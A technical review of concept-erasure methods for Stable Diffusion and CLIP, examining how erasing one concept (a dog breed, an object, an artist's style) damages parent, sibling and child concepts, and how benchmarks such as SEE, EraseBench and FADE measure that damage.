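# Collateral effects of visual concept erasure on parent, sibling and child concepts

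## How a concept is erased from an image generator or from CLIP

Concept erasure edits a trained image model so that it stops generating or recognising one chosen thing, called the target concept, such as an artist's style, a celebrity's face, nudity or a breed of dog. The edit changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and avoids training a new model from scratch. Most of the research deals with text-to-image generators, especially Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. A smaller part deals with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Erasure from CLIP succeeds when the model no longer matches a photograph of the target with the target's name.

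Erasing one concept often changes related ones. Removing one dog breed can make the model worse at other breeds, but removing "vehicle" can leave "car" intact.

### Why anyone erases concepts

The field dates from 2023, when two groups published methods at about the same time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) addressed concerns about copyright and unsafe images. Users of Stable Diffusion had found that it could imitate an artist named in the prompt, and several artists had sued the model's makers. The first release included a filter for explicit images, but anyone with the code could switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers filtered the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. The new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a set of 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 796 for version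 1.4.

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that creators should be able to opt out at any time, and that retraining a large model for every request would take far too much computation. Privacy is another motive, because the data scraped from the web also contain personal photographs.

Companies may want a concept erased for commercial reasons. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, imagine a carmaker, Oudi, that has retired its A1 sedan and wants CLIP to unlearn it. They expect many such requests from regulators, businesses and users who have no access to the training data and can only describe in words what they want removed.

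Oudi wants only one sedan erased, and presumably wants CLIP to keep recognising the A1 as a car and telling the company's other models apart. Kumari and colleagues had the same concern about Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous cat. They wanted a model that could no longer draw her to still draw other breeds of cat. Someone who wants all nudity erased may accept some damage to related concepts, but someone who wants one breed or one sedan erased has much less reason to, and the related concepts at risk are the ones that look most like the target.

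### The category tree

A category tree makes it exact which concepts are "related". Tan and Gong took the broader classes for their dog breeds from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. A small tree of that sort, much simplified, looks like this:

```
animal
├── dog
│   ├── spaniel
│   │   ├── Welsh springer spaniel
│   │   └── cocker spaniel
│   └── retriever
│       └── golden retriever
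└── cat
    └── Siamese cat
```

Suppose the target is "spaniel". Its parent is "dog", the class directly above it, and its children are "Welsh springer spaniel" and "cocker spaniel". "Retriever" is a sibling because it is also directly under "dog". "Siamese cat" is a cousin because its parent, "cat", is a sibling of "dog".

These relations depend on which concept is the target. If the target is "Welsh springer spaniel", "spaniel" becomes the parent, "cocker spaniel" a sibling and "golden retriever" a cousin, and the target has no children in this drawing.

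*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree that runs from "vehicle" to "car" to "red car", so some of its child concepts are the parent object with an adjective added, rather than biological or commercial kinds. A result on "red car" may not hold for "Welsh springer spaniel", though both are child concepts.

### From a prompt to an image

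Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A latent is a compressed version of an image, a much smaller grid of numbers that keeps what a viewer would notice. An encoder produces the latent, and a decoder turns it back into pixels.

Between encoder and decoder works the denoiser, a neural network of a type known as a U-Net. During training, the procedure adds random noise to the latent of a captioned image, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise. If $z_t$ is the noisy latent at noise level $t$, $c$ the caption, $\epsilon$ the true noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of a denoiser with weights $\theta$, training makes the average of

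$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2$$

as small as it can. Generation then runs the process backwards:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, called embeddings, one for each word or piece of a word.
2. The program draws a latent of pure random noise.
3. The denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, given the embeddings, and the program takes some of it away. This step repeats, often 50 times.
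4. The decoder turns the cleaned latent into a picture.

The prompt affects the image in step 3, through the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Each location in the half-finished image supplies a query vector. Each text embedding $c_i$ supplies a key vector $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_v c_i$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are matrices of learned weights. The layer compares each query with every key, turns the matches into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. Roughly, the keys determine where in the image a word applies, and the values determine what it contributes there. *A-STAR* (2023) shows attention maps for a prompt with a cat and a bird, in which each animal's word attends to the part of the image containing that animal. Each layer applies the same $W_k$ and $W_v$ to every word of every prompt.

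Other parts of the denoiser depend less directly on the prompt's wording. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, but self-attention, in which parts of the image use information from one another, supplied car features in both pictures.

One more device matters for erasure. At each step the denoiser usually runs twice, once with the prompt, which gives a prediction $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$, and once with an empty prompt, which gives $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$. The program then exaggerates the difference:

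$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + \alpha\,[\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

This is classifier-free guidance, which pushes the image towards the prompt. Reversing the sign of the bracket pushes the image away from the prompt.

### What CLIP does

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors in a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs (they used 32,768) and compares every image with every caption. It raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs, so that their vectors point in closer directions, and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones.

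CLIP can then classify images into classes that nobody fixed in advance, which is called "zero-shot" classification. The user puts each candidate name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the picture. A softmax converts the similarities between the picture's vector and the sentence vectors into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

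CLIP's answer depends on the names it can choose from. If the list is "dog", "cat" and "horse", a photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel tests whether CLIP recognizes a dog, while a list of forty breeds tests whether it recognizes the breed. A researcher can therefore check separately whether an edited CLIP has lost the breed and whether it has lost the broader concept "dog".

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder for step 1, and researchers often use CLIP to judge whether an edited generator still draws a concept.

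### The erasure objective

Most erasure methods for generators are variations on one idea, which Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, put into a single formula. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the unedited model and $\theta'$ for those of the edited one. Let $c_e$ be the target concept, $c_r$ a replacement concept, and $K$ a list of concepts to hold in place. Slightly generalised, and leaving out the latent and the noise level, the objective is

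$$\min_{\theta'} \; \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_r)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{c_k \in K} \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_k) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_k)\|^2 .$$

The left-hand term trains the edited model to respond to the target's name as the unedited model responds to the replacement, so a prompt for Grumpy Cat produces a generic cat. The right-hand term penalises any change in the response to the concepts in $K$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. In the version by Bui and colleagues, $K$ contains a single neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string.

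The objective has no term for a concept that is missing from $K$. If the target is "spaniel" and $K$ holds only "a photo", the objective doesn't penalize changes to "retriever". Whether "retriever" changes depends on how the weight update for "spaniel" affects it.

The replacement has no standard name. Depending on the paper, it is called the anchor, the surrogate, the destination or, confusingly, the target.

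### Families of methods

**Fine-tuning the denoiser.** The method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), needs only the target's name. A frozen copy of the model predicts the noise with the target as prompt and again with no prompt, and the edited model learns to output the guidance formula with its sign reversed:

$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{target}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}],$$

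where $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ are the frozen copy's two predictions and $\eta$ is the strength of the push. The replacement is then whatever lies on the far side of an unprompted image from the target, and no second term protects anything. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and acts mainly when the prompt names the target. ESD-u trains the other layers and acts more globally. In the example images for Van Gogh, ESD-u also stripped parts of his manner from other artists' styles, and ESD-x mostly left them alone.

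Concept Ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, replaces the target concept with another named concept. To erase Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing "cat", generated 1,000 images from them, and then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. They trained the model to predict the same noise for the altered prompt as for the original, and added an ordinary training loss on the cat images to preserve "cat" itself. The edit takes about five minutes. Their first attempt maximised the model's error on images of the target while penalising large changes to the weights, but it gave worse results on closely related concepts.

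**Closed-form edits.** *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which changes only the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. These matrices multiply the text embeddings directly, so the objective is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes under a minute with no training. The user supplies the concepts to erase, a replacement for each, and a list of concepts to preserve. In the tests on objects such as the French horn, the researchers deliberately left the preservation list empty to see how much the edits would interfere with other concepts.

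*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECE, which repeats the UCE edit. After each round, RECE computes an embedding that still makes the model generate the target concept, then erases that embedding too. The whole process takes about three seconds. Erasing unconstrained embeddings badly damaged images of unrelated concepts, so Gong and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the embeddings small.

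**Small added adapters.** Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, freeze the original weights and attach a tiny module, SPM, to the model's layers. A layer that computed $Wx$ now computes $Wx + (v_{reg}^{\top} x)\,v_{sig}$, which adds a fixed vector, $v_{sig}$, in proportion to how well the input matches another, $v_{reg}$. A second loss samples other concepts and penalises changes to their outputs. The sampling favours concepts whose embeddings are far from the target's, so that synonyms of the target are erased too. A sibling with a similar embedding presumably also gets little protection.

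*MACE* (2024) aims to erase large sets of concepts at once. According to the benchmark paper *EMMA* (2025), it combines a closed-form edit of cross-attention with several LoRA modules, small trainable additions to existing weight matrices. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) adds a small eraser after each cross-attention layer, with 0.37% as many parameters as the denoiser. The eraser learns from the same reversed guidance as ESD, and a penalty discourages changes outside the image region that attends to the target's name. This protects the background of a picture more directly than it protects a sibling breed in the same place.

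**Editing the text encoder.** AdvUnlearn, the method in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), edits the text encoder, which changes the embeddings before they reach the denoiser. An encoder edited for one generator might therefore work in others. The method trains the encoder to resist adversarial prompts designed to bring back the erased concept, and includes a training term to retain image quality.

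**Unlearning a class in CLIP.** CLIP draws nothing, so Tan and Gong need no replacement picture. They collect images of the target class and fine-tune CLIP until another label fits each image better than the true one. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl[0,\; m + \mathrm{sim}(x,y) - \max_{y' \neq y} \mathrm{sim}(x,y')\bigr],$$

which falls to zero once some other label wins by the margin $m$, so the forgetting does not run on without limit. Two further terms tie the edited model's probabilities to those of the unedited one, over the parent classes and over the remaining fine-grained classes. Both use only images of the target. The siblings' own photographs never enter the training, and CLIP's hold on them rests on how it scores pictures of something else.

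The field began with generator methods from 2023 and 2024, which are still the standard baselines. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE, RECE, SPM, MACE and AdvUnlearn as baselines on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ESD as a baseline for flow-matching models, a newer kind of generator, and *Obliviate* (2026) extends negative guidance to autoregressive image generators, which do not use diffusion.

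These edits remove less than the word "erasure" suggests. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, ordinary prompts still produced Van Gogh's style 2% of the time after ESD was used to erase it. An attack that bypasses the prompt and works on the image side recovered the style 60% of the time, compared with 76% for the unedited model. Much of the ability to paint like Van Gogh was still in the weights, and the edit had mainly changed the link between his name and the style.

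## Which changes count as damage, and how they are measured

If an edit removed "spaniel" from Stable Diffusion perfectly, the model could no longer draw any spaniel, including Welsh springer and cocker spaniels. It would draw retrievers as well as before, and given the prompt "a dog", it would still draw dogs, but never a spaniel. Real edits erase too little and change too much. The erasure is incomplete if the model can still draw a cocker spaniel. If its drawings of retrievers get worse, that is spillover, an unwanted change to a concept that the edit should have left alone.

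Tan and Gong hold an edited CLIP to a similar standard: it should lose the breed but not the dog.

### The erase set and the keep set

Saha and colleagues turned this standard into definitions for SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), their benchmark for image generators. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be all the concepts in a tree and $e$ the target. The erase set $\mathcal{E}$ holds the target and everything below it. The keep set $\mathcal{P}$, which Saha and colleagues call the preserve set, holds the rest:

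$$\mathcal{E} = \{e\} \cup \{\text{everything below } e\}, \qquad \mathcal{P} = \mathcal{C} \setminus \mathcal{E}.$$

SEE contains 79 everyday objects. A prompt can give an object a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic), or leave any of these out, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object. If the target is "cup", the erase set holds all 64 cup prompts, from "cup" to "large blue metallic cup". The keep set holds the other 4,992 prompts, such as "wine glass" and "small red wooden giraffe".

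The target determines whether each other concept should be erased or preserved. For example, losing "red cup" is a success when the target is "cup" but damage when the target is "blue cup".

### Hard cases

A synonym of the target belongs in the erase set. WordNet stores "couch" and "sofa" as one entry, so a tree built from it treats them as the same concept. SEE has only one name for each object and does not test "sofa".

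It is often less clear which names are synonyms. Bui and colleagues collected candidates with ChatGPT, thesauruses and image searches, then used the unedited model to generate pictures of each one. They kept a candidate if a classifier ranked the original concept in its top five for more than half of the pictures. Their synonyms for "English springer" include "Welsh springer spaniel", which is a different breed. Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, treat the two breeds as neighbours. They erased the Welsh springer and counted any loss of the English springer as damage, which is the measure needed when the goal is to remove a single breed.

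Adjectives cause a different problem because they can give a concept several parents, which turns the tree into a network. Erasing "car" should also erase "red car", since a red car is a car. But if the target is "red car", its child "small red car" is also a child of "small car". "Small car" is in the keep set, although the model may well respond to that prompt with a small red car.

The same question arises for the prompt "dog" after someone has erased a breed. Thakral and colleagues require the probability of drawing the target to approach zero for every possible prompt, which includes "dog". They also require the probabilities of all other concepts to stay about the same. Both requirements can't hold exactly. If the unedited model responds to "dog" with a Welsh springer in a fraction $p$ of its images, those images have to become something else. The mildest solution keeps the balance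 among the other breeds as it was:

$$P'(y \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{dog})}{1-p} \quad \text{for every breed } y \text{ except the target.}$$

With $p$ at 5%, a breed that made up 10% of the dog pictures would make up about 10.5% after the erasure, so even a perfect erasure changes the parent a little. A test that only checks whether "dog" still produces a dog can't show whether the erased breed has gone from those pictures. This matters a great deal for some requests, because someone who wants their face removed presumably also wants it gone from pictures generated from the prompt "a man".

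Sometimes it is unclear how much a request covers. Tan and Gong give the example of a request to unlearn a public figure, which leaves open whether the model should also lose the person's past actions, associated works or wider influence on society. A category tree doesn't resolve this, because a politician's speeches are not a kind of politician. Until the requester clarifies, nobody can tell whether losing the ability to depict a famous speech is a success or damage.

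Benchmark designers have to decide which concepts should be erased along with the target and which should be kept, and some of their decisions are debatable. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark EraseBench, which lists "boxing" among the concepts to keep when the target is "fight". But boxing is arguably a kind of fight, in which case it should be erased too.

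### Detection rates

To compare a model before and after an edit, researchers prompt both versions for the same concept, generate many images, and use another model to count how many images contain it. Let $G(c)$ be the percentage of images in which this judging model detects concept $c$ before the edit, and $G_e(c)$ the percentage after the erasure of $e$. Bui and colleagues measure the damage to $c$ as the drop

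$$\Delta(e, c) = G(c) - G_e(c).$$

For example, Saha and colleagues used UCE to erase "cup" and then prompted the edited model for a wine glass. CLIP detected one in 47.38% of the images, compared with 91.17% for the unedited model, so $\Delta(\text{cup}, \text{wine glass})$ is about 44 percentage points. The order of the two names matters because, as Bui and colleagues found, erasing one concept can harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first.

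The score before erasure matters because the unedited model draws some things badly. Bui and colleagues tested 25 concepts and found two, "oboe" and "bell cote", that the unedited model managed to draw only about 60% of the time. Both got worse whichever concept they erased, even when it was Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. A drop in "oboe" after erasing "French horn" is therefore weak evidence that damage spreads between related instruments. The drop would have to be larger than the one after an unrelated erasure.

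SEE averages the detection rates over each set:

$$A_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{E}} G_e(c), \qquad A_{\text{preserve}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{P}} G_e(c).$$

Target accuracy should be low and preserve accuracy high, but preserve accuracy is averaged over such a large keep set that siblings hardly affect it. "Cup" has six siblings under "kitchen" (bottle, wine glass, fork, knife, spoon and bowl), and the keep set has 78 objects. If accuracy on all six fell to zero and nothing else changed, preserve accuracy would fall only from about 92% to 85%. The largest superclasses have only ten members. Preserve accuracy for UCE, the best of the six methods in SEE, is about 67%, so the losses must extend well beyond siblings.

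Thakral and colleagues avoid this dilution by averaging over only the $K$ concepts nearest to the target, with $K = 5$. They call the result adjacency accuracy:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{adj}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c \in N(e)} G_e(c),$$

where $N(e)$ is the set of neighbours. Erasing accuracy, $A_{\text{er}} = 100 - G_e(e)$, is the percentage of images prompted with the target's name in which the classifier does not find the target.

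Adjacency accuracy is measured after the edit, so a reader also needs the score from before the edit to know the damage. The five neighbours of the Welsh springer averaged about 95.5% in the unedited model, so an adjacency accuracy of 20% means a loss of roughly 75 points. For the bank swallow, a neighbour of the barn swallow, the published score is 9.79% in the unedited model and 93.60% after Thakral and colleagues erased the barn swallow with their own method. The first figure may be a misprint. If it is correct, the edit changed the bank swallow greatly, but its high adjacency accuracy would be misread as excellent preservation.

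Detection rates also miss damage that leaves the object recognisable. The distortions in EraseBench include misaligned body parts, and a tiger with a misplaced leg can still be recognised as a tiger. Amara and colleagues scored images with a model trained on people's ratings of generated pictures. After UCE erased "cat", the score for freedom from visible distortions fell from 87.71 to 72.44 on related animals. With the same method, CLIP's detection rate for similar objects, averaged over ten targets, fell only from 85.0% to 82.7%.

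SEE measures another change of this sort, which it calls attribute leakage. The prompt names an attribute of the target and a second object, such as "a blue couch and a potted plant". After "couch" is erased, the plant may turn blue, which a test that checks only for the presence of a potted plant would miss. CLIP detected the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of the unedited model's images and in 52% to 61% after erasure, depending on the method.

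### Combining erasure and preservation in one score

An edit that does nothing preserves every neighbour, and an edit that wrecks the model erases every target. Thakral and colleagues therefore combine the two accuracies in the Erasing-Retention Balance (ERB) score, their harmonic mean:

$$\text{ERB} = \frac{2\,A_{\text{er}}\,\hat{A}_{\text{adj}}}{A_{\text{er}} + \hat{A}_{\text{adj}} + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Their results for the Welsh springer spaniel show how it works:

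- ESD had an erasing accuracy of 100 and an adjacency accuracy of 20, so its score is $2 \times 100 \times 20 / 120$, or about 33.
- Concept Ablation had 63 and 66.67, so its score is $2 \times 63 \times 66.67 / 129.67$, or about 65.

An ordinary average would give ESD a score of 60, almost as high as Concept Ablation's. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a method can't score high by erasing a whole family of breeds. The unedited model would have a harmonic mean of about 2 because it erases almost nothing.

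But Concept Ablation's 65 is nearly twice ESD's score, even though the classifier still detected the target in 37% of its images. A company that has promised to remove the breed would probably call that a failure. The formula weights erasure and preservation equally, whatever the request, so a method that erased 20% and preserved 100% would also score 33.

ESD's adjacency accuracy of 20% averages over very different scores for individual neighbours: 0% for three breeds (the Brittany spaniel, English springer and English setter), 40% for the cocker spaniel and about 61% for the Sussex spaniel. Nearly all of ESD's scores for individual neighbours in these tests are multiples of ten, which suggests that they are based on very few images. With ten images per breed, a true rate of 40% could easily be measured as 20% or 60%.

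EraseBench combines three CLIP detection rates. Efficacy is the rate for the target, generality is the rate for its synonyms and paraphrases, and sensitivity is the rate for similar concepts that should survive. Despite their names, efficacy and generality should be low. The summary score is the harmonic mean of $100 - \text{efficacy}$, $100 - \text{generality}$ and sensitivity. When Amara and colleagues tested ESD on visually similar objects, efficacy was 24.5, generality was 50.5 and sensitivity was 65.9, for a score of 61.7.

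A combined score can also be low when an edit has done no damage at all. Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *DYME*, erase concepts with small adapters that switch on only when the prompt asks for something on the erase list. Kept concepts therefore come out just as they do in the unedited model. Their benchmark, ErasureBench-H, contains characters grouped by series and brand, and its harmonic accuracy is the harmonic mean of successful erasure and preservation. (The printed formula is garbled, but the published scores match this definition.)

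DYME's preservation equalled the unedited model's for both small brands (61.5%) and large brands (7.5%), so the drop from the unedited model, $\Delta$, would be zero in both cases. Its harmonic accuracy, however, was 74.2 for small brands and only 13.0 for large ones. An image passes the large-brand test only if CLIP's five best-matching characters all belong to the requested brand, which is rare even for images from the unedited model. DYME also erased large brands less well, but perfect erasure would have raised its harmonic accuracy only to about 14.

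### What "near" means

Adjacency accuracy depends on which concepts count as neighbours, and researchers have several ways to choose them.

Taxonomic distance is the number of steps between two concepts in a category tree such as WordNet. In the small tree of animals drawn earlier, the Welsh springer is two steps from the cocker spaniel (up to "spaniel" and down again), four from the golden retriever and five from the Siamese cat. The count depends on how finely the tree's makers divided each branch, and siblings in a coarse tree may have little in common. For example, SEE takes its objects and their groups from MS-COCO, a collection of labelled photographs whose "furniture" group includes the couch, the toilet and the potted plant.

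The cosine between text embeddings shows how close together CLIP's text encoder places two names. Saha and colleagues use it as one of their two measures. It needs no images, but it depends on wording, so "dog" and "hot dog", both in SEE, could score as closer than their meanings justify.

Thakral and colleagues identify neighbouring classes by comparing generated images, a method they chose for cases where no taxonomy is available. They generate images of every class with the unedited model, pass them through CLIP's image encoder, average the vectors for each class and compute the cosine between the averages. For ImageNet classes, they report that the resulting neighbours closely match groups that other researchers had put together by hand.

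Their bird results show that visual similarity doesn't always follow kinship. The white-breasted nuthatch scores 92.50 out of 100 for similarity to the blue jay, while the green jay scores 91.91. The lazuli bunting also scores closer to the barn swallow than the cliff swallow does. The scores are also very close together. The ten breeds nearest to the Welsh springer spaniel all score between 92 and 99, and the English setter, which isn't a spaniel, scores slightly higher than the cocker spaniel (95.12 to 95.10).

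SEE's other distance measure is the number of attributes that must change to turn one prompt into another. "Red cup" and "blue cup" are one change apart, and "cup" and "small red wooden cup" are three apart. In SEE's tree, however, every variant is directly under its object, so "small red wooden cup" is one step from "cup". The definition covers only attribute changes and doesn't specify how to count replacing "cup" with "wine glass".

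Bui and colleagues rank neighbours by a classifier's mistakes, so the ranking depends on the classifier as well as on the dogs. They generated 500 pictures of an English springer with the unedited model and counted how often each other class appeared among the classifier's top ten predictions. The Clumber spaniel appeared for 315 pictures, the English setter for 160, the Blenheim spaniel for 45 and the Border collie for 39.

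These measures of closeness often give the same nearest concepts, but they are not interchangeable. A finding that damage grows with text similarity does not establish that it grows with closeness in a concept tree.

### What the benchmarks contain

| Benchmark | Contents | How it chooses or ranks related concepts | Who or what judges the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEE, by Saha and colleagues | 79 objects in 11 superclasses; 5,056 prompts, four images each | MS-COCO groups for the tree; text cosine and attribute changes for distance | CLIP and three question-answering models |
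| NetFive, by Bui and colleagues | 5 groups of 5 ImageNet classes; 500 images per class | A classifier's frequent guesses for pictures of the group's main class | ResNet-50, an image classifier |
| FADE's fine-grained tests, by Thakral and colleagues | 3 dog breeds, 3 flowers and 3 birds as targets, with 5 neighbours each; 4 more targets from ImageNet | Cosine of image features | ResNet-50; 40 people |
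| EraseBench, by Amara and colleagues | More than 100 concepts; over 10 prompts per concept, 10 images each | Suggestions from language models and ImageNet's hierarchy, checked by people | CLIP, a question-answering system, an image-quality model; 11 people |
| ErasureBench-H, by Liu and colleagues | 27 brands, 73 series and 300 characters | Place in a brand–series–character hierarchy | CLIP |

FADE is the erasure method that Thakral and colleagues propose, and the tests in the table are the ones they designed for it.

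NetFive covers dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. The "dog" group contains the five breeds named above, and the "building" group contains a church, a monastery, a bell cote, a dome and a library. The groups are small enough for Bui and colleagues to erase each concept in turn and record the effect on all 25, which gives a full table of $\Delta$ values. None of the other benchmarks has a published table this complete.

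EraseBench sorts its concepts by four relations: visual similarity, similar artistic style, "subset-superset", and pairs that often go together, such as lock and key. These labels don't always match a category tree, so anyone using EraseBench to study parents and children has to re-sort the concepts first. The "paraphrases" of "dog" include "beagle" and "poodle", which are children, so the generality score partly measures how well an edit removes subclasses. The main "subset-superset" list consists mostly of siblings. For example, guppy and clownfish should be kept when "goldfish" is erased, and espresso and cappuccino when "latte" is erased. A supplementary list of sensitive concepts does contain a parent, "weapon", which should survive the erasure of "gun".

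ErasureBench-H has a true hierarchy, based on ownership. Simba belongs under *The Lion King*, which belongs under Disney, but he may look nothing like another Disney character. Liu and colleagues report results by level and by the number of characters a target covers, up to 62. They don't distinguish damage to characters in the same series from damage to another brand's characters.

The EMMA benchmark also tests whether an edited model can still draw concepts that look like the target. These concepts are related to the target by appearance, rather than as its parent, sibling or child in a hierarchy.

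None of the five benchmarks in the table reports damage by the number of steps between concepts in a taxonomy. SEE comes closest, because it has a tree and a large keep set, but Saha and colleagues plot its results against text cosine and attribute changes. Its tree would also give a very coarse scale, because two different objects are either two steps apart, if they share a superclass, or four.

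### When the classifier confuses siblings

All these measures assume that the judging model can tell the concepts apart, and siblings are where it is most likely to fail. A little algebra shows how its errors affect the measured damage. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the images prompted with a sibling's name really show that sibling. Let $s$ be the chance that the classifier detects it when it is there, and $f$ the chance that it reports the sibling when the picture shows something else. The measured rate is then

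$$G = q\,s + (1-q)\,f.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same before and after the edit, the measured drop is

$$\Delta = (q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}})(s - f).$$

The classifier's confusion therefore shrinks the damage by the factor $s - f$.

Results from Bui and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Their main measure counts a picture as a success if the right class is among the classifier's five best guesses, because a classifier easily mistakes one breed for another. By this measure, 97.8% of the unedited model's pictures of English springers count as English springers, but so do 72.5% of its pictures of Welsh springers, so $s - f$ is about 0.25. An edit that turned every English springer into a Welsh one would therefore lower the score by only 25 points.

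Under the stricter rule that the classifier's first guess must be correct, the two figures are 92.4% and 2.5%, so the same edit would lower the score by about 90 points. Accepting a correct answer among the top five guesses allows for the classifier's mistakes, but it also gives credit to an edited model that draws the wrong breed. Bui and colleagues calculated both measures, and the stricter one is more informative for sibling breeds.

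Thakral and colleagues dealt with the confusion by training their classifier further on 1,000 generated pictures of each breed, flower and bird. It then recognised most classes in the unedited model's pictures more than 90% of the time. However, it learned to recognise a Malinois as Stable Diffusion draws it, which may differ from a real one. The classifier is therefore suited to testing whether an edit has changed anything, but it could exaggerate the damage if an edited model draws the right breed slightly differently.

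Using several judging models is another safeguard. Saha and colleagues compared CLIP with three models that answer questions such as "Is there a cup in the image?". For every erasure method, the four models gave preserve accuracies within three points of one another, and UCE scored highest with all four. This is good evidence that the judgments are reliable for objects as distinct as cups and giraffes, but it doesn't show that the same models could tell two spaniel breeds apart.

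Human judgements don't resolve the question either. Thakral and colleagues showed 40 participants real examples of each class, then had each participant judge 81 generated images. FADE's erasing accuracy was at least 99.6% for all nine targets when measured by the classifier, but 51.94% when measured by the participants' judgements. The ranking of two older methods also reversed. Averaged over the nine targets, the ERB scores for Concept Ablation and ESD were about 63 and 33 with the classifier, but 38 and 49 with the participants' judgements. (The paper's main text swaps those last two scores, but the figures in its supplement confirm this order.) Thakral and colleagues published no human score for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from incomplete erasure and how much from participants' difficulty in distinguishing similar classes, such as Welsh springer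 and Brittany spaniels.

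## Damage to sibling concepts in image generators

Erasing a single dog breed from Stable Diffusion usually damages other breeds, and some methods leave the model unable to draw the closest ones. These findings are consistent across experiments, but results for more distant concepts vary. In one study, erasing a breed barely affects the model's images of trucks and churches. In another, erasing one household object makes the model noticeably worse at everything else.

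### Dogs, flowers and birds

Thakral and colleagues ran the most direct test of damage to siblings. They erased three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and used a classifier to check images of each target and its five nearest classes. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the Welsh springer spaniel and the averages over all nine targets.

| Method | Welsh springer: target gone | Welsh springer: neighbours kept | Nine targets: target gone | Nine targets: neighbours kept |
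|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.9 | 95.5 | 2.8 | 94.9 |
| SPM | 57.8 | 65.1 | 69.7 | 77.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 63.0 | 66.7 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| UCE | 98.2 | 41.8 | 99.4 | 44.8 |
| ESD | 100 | 20.0 | 100 | 21.4 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 98.8 | 0.2 | 92.3 | 2.1 |
| Receler | 100 | 2.4 | 100 | 1.8 |

Forget-Me-Not weakens the cross-attention to the target's name. Every method that removed the target from more than 90% of images kept, on average, fewer than half of the neighbouring concepts.

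SPM and Concept Ablation appear to damage sibling concepts less, but they also left much of the target in place. After SPM erased "Pomeranian", the neighbouring breeds still scored 95%, close to the unedited model's 99%, but the model still drew a Pomeranian in two-thirds of the images. SPM erased the German shepherd more thoroughly, removing it from 99% of images, while the neighbouring breeds' score fell from 98% to 71%. Thorough erasure can therefore do much less damage to siblings than it did under ESD or Receler, though the damage was still substantial.

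The older methods had little help preserving sibling concepts in this test. Thakral and colleagues put only the broader class ("dog", "flower" or "bird") on UCE's list of concepts to preserve. UCE's 41.8% is therefore a result for unprotected siblings, and a user who listed the other spaniels might lose fewer of them.

The damage also varied among the five neighbours. When SPM erased the Welsh springer, the English springer fell from 90% to 24%, but the Sussex spaniel fell only from nearly 100% to 89%.

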